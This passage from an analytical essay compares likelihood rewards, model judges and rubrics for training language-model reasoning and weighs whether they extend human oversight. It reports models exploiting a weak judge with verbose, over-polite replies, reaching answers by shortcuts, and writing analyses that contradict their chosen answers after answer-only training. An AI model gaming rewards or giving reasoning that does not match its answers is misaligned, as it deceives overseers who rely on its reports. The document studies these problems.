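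| Training | Final judge score (out of 2) | Mean log-probability of real replies | Preferred to the real reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −3.56 | 36.5 |
| Judge, no thought | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0 |
| Judge, with thought | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0 |
| Log-probability, no thought | | −1.72 | 47.25 |
| Log-probability, with thought | | −1.24 | 49.75 |

The judge-trained models learned to write long, overly polite replies that repeated earlier turns, asked needless questions or offered several alternatives in brackets. Using a thought helped the model exploit the judge more effectively, so the judge scored its replies higher even as the real replies became far less probable under the model. The raters never preferred a reply from either model.

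The experiment shows that a small judge can fail badly. Gandhi and colleagues found that the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that they could not afford to use in training. The experiment is only weak evidence that thoughts improve the replies people read, because the lead of 2.5 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning is about five of 200 judgments.

Ranard cites the study in support of scoring the real continuation directly, and likelihood and human preference did agree in it. But the raters were looking for natural replies, which in small talk are usually typical ones, whereas readers of a novel want more than a typical chapter.

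### From a likelier chapter to a good plan

Suppose that in a novel, Mara confronts her uncle about the boat on which her brother drowned. In one possible chapter he confesses. In another he lies, and she notices that he knows a detail she never mentioned. An editor considers the two chapters equally good, but the author wrote the confession. With invented perplexities, VR-CLI would score the plans like this:

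| Plan | Perplexity of the author's chapter | Improvement (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.00 | | |
| The uncle confesses | 11.70 | 2.5 | 1 |
| The uncle lies | 12.12 | −1.0 | 0 |

If the author had written the lie, the rewards could have been reversed, because they depend on which plan agrees with the author and not on the editor's opinion. Direct Reasoning Optimization would probably widen the gap between the rewards, because it would give extra weight to the words that distinguish a confession from a lie.

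Averaging over many novels does not solve the problem, because a reward can favour whichever choice is most common, as in the earlier case of three good answers. VR-CLI's thresholds can also favour plans that make no choice. Suppose authors use three plots equally often in scenes like this one. A plan that picks one plot earns 1 if it matches the author's and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is one third. A vague plan, in which the talk grows tense and Mara learns something, might improve perplexity by 0.5% whichever plot the author used, and earn 0.5 each time. Training would then favour the vague plan, which leaves the hardest decision to the model that writes the chapter.

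A plan can also earn a high reward for helping to predict a dull chapter. Suppose the author's next chapter describes the family packing for a camping trip, item by item. A plan that lists the tent, the lamp and the tinned soup makes many otherwise unpredictable words easier to predict and could earn the full reward. A plan in which Mara finds the boat's logbook in her uncle's bag might lead to a much better chapter, but it would earn nothing if it made the packing less probable. Measuring the improvement in prediction gives some protection against clichés, which the scorer can predict without a plan, but not against details that are hard to guess and not worth reading.

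Treating a plan as good because it made the author's chapter more likely assumes that the chapter is better than what the model would otherwise write. This is usually true in Gurung and Lapata's data because they chose novels partly for popularity and critical acclaim, so the judgment of quality came from the people who praised those books. If the novels were bad, the same reward would train a planner to anticipate bad chapters.

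Even with good novels, improvement in perplexity is only weakly related to readers' preferences. Gurung and Lapata compared the two in 60 pairs and found a rank correlation of 0.33, which means that the ranking by perplexity accounts for about a ninth of the variation in the ranking by preference. Ranard points out that the number of valid continuations grows quickly with length, and interprets likelihood scores on such tasks as averages over many items rather than judgments of single ones. The planner had 1,004 chapters to average over, and each update compared plans for the same chapter against a single reference.

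### What only readers can show

Human raters can give equal credit to two different chapters, which is impossible with a likelihood computed on only one of them. They can also find faults in the model's own text. Gurung and Lapata chose the version of their fine-tuned model with the lowest loss on the validation novels, meaning the one that gave the novels' chapters the highest likelihood, but the chapters it wrote still fell into loops. The loss doesn't reveal this fault because it is computed with teacher forcing, so the model never has to continue from its own repetitions.

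In early trials, readers almost always preferred the author's chapter to a generated one, so Gurung and Lapata left the authors' chapters out of the main comparisons. A likelihood reward uses the author's chapter as its standard and never scores the generated one, so a planner can pass the 2% threshold on every chapter even if readers always prefer the author's version.

The readers agreed only weakly with one another. They also judged each chapter from summaries, character notes and the previous chapter instead of reading the novels, so we can't tell from their preferences whether a generated chapter would work for someone who had read everything before it.

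## Whether likelihood rewards extend oversight to tasks without checkers

Expert readers can judge a few dozen chapters, but a training run produces many thousands of attempts. The hope behind likelihood rewards is that an existing reference can stand in for the expert. People would then keep some control over what a model learns, which is called *oversight*, even on tasks where no program can check the answer. The argument has four premises:

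1. References exist for many tasks that have no verifier.
2. Better reasoning makes those references more likely.
3. This link survives training that pushes the likelihood up.
4. Reasoning that earns the reward is sound enough to trust.

### Which tasks have references

References exist for tasks that people have already answered, such as the tenancy question, the textbook proof and the next chapter of a published novel. But oversight is hardest for tasks whose answers nobody knows, and these have no references either.

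For some tasks, such as forecasting an election or a drug trial, a model can reason before the result is out, and the published result then becomes the reference. The policy cannot have memorised it, and nobody has to write it for training. However, most forecasts have short answers that a program can check, so a likelihood reward adds most when the result is a longer text, such as the discussion section of a paper that has not yet been published. The delay is a bigger problem, because a question about 2040 gives no reward until 2040. Even then, the outcome doesn't show what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

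Likelihood rewards need a reference answer, and some tasks don't have one. Nobody can supply a reference for whether a city should have built trams instead of a ring road 50 years ago. An open mathematical conjecture also has no reference proof, although Lean could check a formal proof if someone found one. Likelihood rewards therefore can't help with some tasks that do have a verifier.

The best reply is that reasoning learned on answered questions may carry over to unanswered ones. VeriFree's policy improved at mathematics without training on it, but researchers could measure this only because mathematics has answer keys. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) instead has a model write a pseudo-reference. That makes training possible, but it does little for human oversight because the standard comes from a model.

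### From better reasoning to a likelier reference

There is good evidence that useful reasoning raises the likelihood of short reference answers. The evidence for long answers is much weaker, and a result from Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggests that there can be almost no link. They scored each reference by its probability after a single reasoning trace and by its average probability over 32 traces. The average gives a clearly higher score if some traces help much more than others.

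For the Llama model trained with the probability reward, averaging over reasoning traces raised the log-probability per token from −1.97 to −1.32 on MATH, but only from −1.2859 to −1.2850 on proofs. The total log-probability therefore rose by about 2 for a three-token answer and 0.3 for a 300-token proof. The model still reasoned at length before each proof, but which trace it wrote hardly affected the proof's likelihood.

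This was a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned almost nothing from its reward on proofs, so its traces may have been equally unhelpful. Xu and colleagues got better results with a 14-billion-parameter model after giving more weight to the few reference words that depended on the reasoning. The second premise also doesn't have to hold for every question. Training can still work when many references reward the wrong trace, as long as better reasoning earns a higher reward on average.

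The quality of a policy's traces may correlate well, on average, with the likelihood of the reference answer before training on this reward. Training can weaken that correlation because it favours whatever raises the likelihood, including stated guesses and other ways of gaming the score. Trainers can detect this in mathematics by comparing likelihood with accuracy, but in tenancy law they have no accuracy figure to compare. Most of the evidence that the correlation holds under training therefore comes from tasks that could have used a checker instead.

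People could still audit a sample of the model's answers. A lawyer can't grade every attempt in a training run, but could grade a hundred every few hundred steps, and the trainer could stop the run if the grades fell while the reward rose. This is a reasonable safeguard for tasks that experts can judge slowly, but it fails for tasks they can't judge at all.

### Correct answers reached by shortcuts

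When no program can check an answer, a person may have to read the reasoning to decide whether to believe the answer. Sound reasoning therefore matters more on these tasks than on mathematics with an answer key.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026) measured how often models reach correct answers to science questions by shortcuts. It counts a solution as hacked if guessing, numerical search or a similar shortcut replaces the step the problem was meant to test. Using a different method from the reference solution doesn't count as hacking, and neither does numerically checking a result already derived.

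Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers used some of these labels to refine the instructions for a panel of three language models, which then judged other solutions by majority vote. The panel saw neither the reference answer nor whether the solution had reached it, and no model judged its own work. The panel agreed with the experts 75% of the time.

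The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. Among solutions whose answers were marked correct on the two harder sets, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model. For GPT-5.5 it was 21.0%.

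The paper's figures, especially the lower ones, could be overestimates. The paper calls them lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the solutions that experts considered hacked and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean ones. But clean solutions usually outnumber hacked ones, so wrong flags can outnumber misses. With those error rates, the panel would flag too many solutions whenever the true share of hacked solutions was below about 30%.

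A hacked solution can also be sound. In one example, the problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The paper counts this as a hack because the search bypasses the intended number theory. But every whole number has only one prime factorization, so a matching product proves the answer is right. The study measures whether models used the skill being tested, which is related to soundness but distinct from it.

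The paper tested a stricter prompt that discouraged shortcuts and let models decline to answer. With this prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of solutions that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. A drop in correct but flagged solutions therefore accounts for 4.8 of the 8.2 points lost.

### What answer-only training does to reasoning

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* examined finished models, so it can't show whether rewards for correct answers caused the shortcuts. Kim, Wang and colleagues tested this directly in chess in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (May 2026). They first fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to analyse three candidate moves in a fixed format, giving a win rate and a likely continuation for each. They then continued training in two ways. One rewarded only the chosen move and the format. The other also rewarded individual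 claims in the analysis, such as whether a move gives check, by comparing them with the rules and the output of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

| Model and training | Best move found (%) | Error in stated win rate | Chosen move agrees with the analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, fine-tuning only | 21.2 | 0.310 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3, move reward | 53.4 | 0.452 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3, move and claim rewards | 53.6 | 0.218 | 97.8 |
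| Distilled Llama, fine-tuning only | 21.5 | 0.346 | 97.8 |
| Distilled Llama, move reward | 54.1 | 0.732 | 31.2 |
| Distilled Llama, move and claim rewards | 54.5 | 0.286 | 98.5 |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but made the analysis worse. After this training, in almost 70% of positions, the Llama model chose a move that its own win rates did not favour. Rewarding the claims in the analysis repaired it but barely changed accuracy, so a reward based on the move alone gave the models almost no incentive to keep their analysis honest.

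The same comparison on GSM8K, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, gave a similar result. Answer-only training after fine-tuning raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of final answers that matched the written reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. Adding rewards for arithmetic claims and consistency gave 76.3% accuracy and 88.9% consistency. The share of arithmetic claims that were correct rose slightly under answer-only training, from 63.8% to 65.8%, although Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that this training also degraded the arithmetic.

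Neither study used a likelihood reward, but such a reward has the same weakness as an answer check. It depends on a trace only through the probability that the scorer assigns to the reference answer afterwards. A search that finds the six primes raises that probability as effectively as a derivation would. A log-likelihood reward's penalty on unfounded guesses doesn't help, because a model that has found and checked an answer by search is no longer guessing. In the chess experiment, a scorer that shared the policy's weights could also learn to ignore the stated win rates. It would then assign a high probability to the best move even after an analysis that favoured another.

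A likelihood reward may do better when the reference is an argument. Finding the key lemma could make much of a textbook proof more likely, while guessing the proof's last line does little to predict the rest. This is the best reason to expect long references to produce sound reasoning. On proofs, however, the small models stopped reasoning almost entirely.

Rewarding claims directly is a more reliable remedy, but it requires a way to check them. Stockfish can check claims about chess and a calculator can check arithmetic, but tenancy law has no comparable checker. Information gain cannot serve as one because it still misses faulty steps and flags many sound ones.

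### Model judges and written rubrics

The main alternatives to likelihood rewards for tasks without checkers grade the answer the policy wrote. A model judge can give the answer a score or apply a *rubric*, which is a list of written criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also tests a judge that compares the answer with a reference, so a trainer who has a reference can use it without rewarding its likelihood.

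| | Reference likelihood | Model judge | Written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A reference for every question and a scorer | A judge that can assess the answers | Good criteria and a judge to apply them |
| What it can miss | Good answers unlike the reference, and faults in the policy's own answers | Plausible errors, especially in polished writing | Anything the criteria leave out or the judge cannot check |
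| Who controls the standard | Mainly whoever wrote the references | The judge's developer and whoever writes its instructions | Whoever writes the criteria, together with the judge |

*Compute as Teacher* criticizes direct judge scores as inconsistent, biased towards long or fluent answers and open to gaming. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that a reward model without a reference cannot tell an invented but plausible step from a valid one by the text alone. It also reports that in medical and scientific question answering, rubrics consistently did better than judges that gave one overall score.

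How well a rubric works still depends on the judge's abilities. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that a judge that only reads a response may fail to verify a mechanical requirement even when the rubric names it, and gives its judge tools to verify such requirements. *Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed and found that the choice of judge still affected the trained policy. The standard is therefore set by both the people who write the criteria and the judge's developer.

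References have a similar problem, because humans may not have written them and the scorer determines how much to penalize each departure from their wording. But the text of a reference is fixed, and people can inspect it before training starts, which is harder to arrange for a judge's verdicts.

Rubrics have a clear advantage when acceptable answers do the same thing but share little text. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to build small web applications. A judge model assessed the code against criteria that people had written with help from a language model. Each criterion described a behaviour, such as a panel that opens after a click. Two programmers could satisfy the same criterion with completely different code, so the likelihood of one reference program would be a poor measure of quality. Reinforcement learning raised the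 pass rate on the main benchmark from 26.85% to 41.25%, but the paper did not compare the rubric reward with a likelihood reward.

Xu and colleagues rank traces by likelihood and use yes-or-no criteria only to reject bad answers. They avoid detailed rubric scores because fine-grained criteria take a lot of work to write, and because adding up many uncertain judgments also adds up their errors. They first check that the reference answer passes each criterion. This guards against impossible requirements, but may also discard a valid criterion that the reference fails.

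### Head-to-head results

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, compared these rewards on the same 10,000 open-ended prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references. The likelihood reward was RLPR's average token probability, and the rubric judge was GPT-4o-mini again. Their own method extracts keywords from up to three references, rewards answers that contain them in the right order, and runs small programs that check features such as length and formatting. The scores are averages over five tests of open-ended instructions:

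| Training of Qwen2.5 base models | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Reference likelihood | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model trained on preferences | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style checks from references | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The likelihood reward beat fine-tuning on the same number of examples by 0.8 and 0.4 points and trailed the rubric judge by 0.8 and 0.5. These differences are too small to rank the three methods reliably. Fine-tuning on ten times as many examples beat all three standard rewards, which matters if references are cheap to produce, as they were here. The keyword method's lead suggests that a reference can be more useful as a source of simple checks than as a text to predict, although Jiang and colleagues designed that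 method.

Other comparisons favoured likelihood. OPERA's reward beat a rubric judge on all four writing benchmarks, and people preferred dialogue models trained on log-probability to those trained by a 3-billion-parameter judge. The quality of the judge probably explains part of why the comparisons disagree. All of these experiments compared how well the rewards improve answers, and none measured whether the reasoning was sound.

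### Better supervised learning or a new domain for reasoning

A sceptic can describe the likelihood reward as supervised learning with better credit assignment. It uses the same questions and references as fine-tuning, and the policy learns which answers are right only from those references. Many versions also include a term that trains the policy directly on the reference. On proofs, the small models stopped producing reasoning traces and matched fine-tuning. On open-ended prompts, the likelihood reward beat fine-tuning by less than a point.

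Yang and colleagues classify training methods by how much human supervision they still need, and likelihood rewards fit two places on their scale. They place rewards based on available references beyond human evaluation, because no person or human-trained judge has to grade each attempt. But they place reference answers supplied for each task at the bottom, as direct human supervision.

The more optimistic view is that these rewards can train reasoning where fine-tuning can't. On MATH, fine-tuning Llama on answers alone lowered its accuracy, while the log-probability reward more than doubled its accuracy using the same references. Xu and colleagues also argue that their reward, which trains only the reasoning traces, is not equivalent to fine-tuning.

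Both views can be right, because one is about where the standard comes from and the other is about what the model learns. Human oversight reaches no further than the available references and whatever people can audit for themselves, as the sceptic says, but the optimist is right that a reference can teach a model to reason without anyone writing out the reasoning, at least on short answers. For long answers, comparing the score after one trace with the average over 32 traces would show whether the choice of trace matters in larger models trained for longer.
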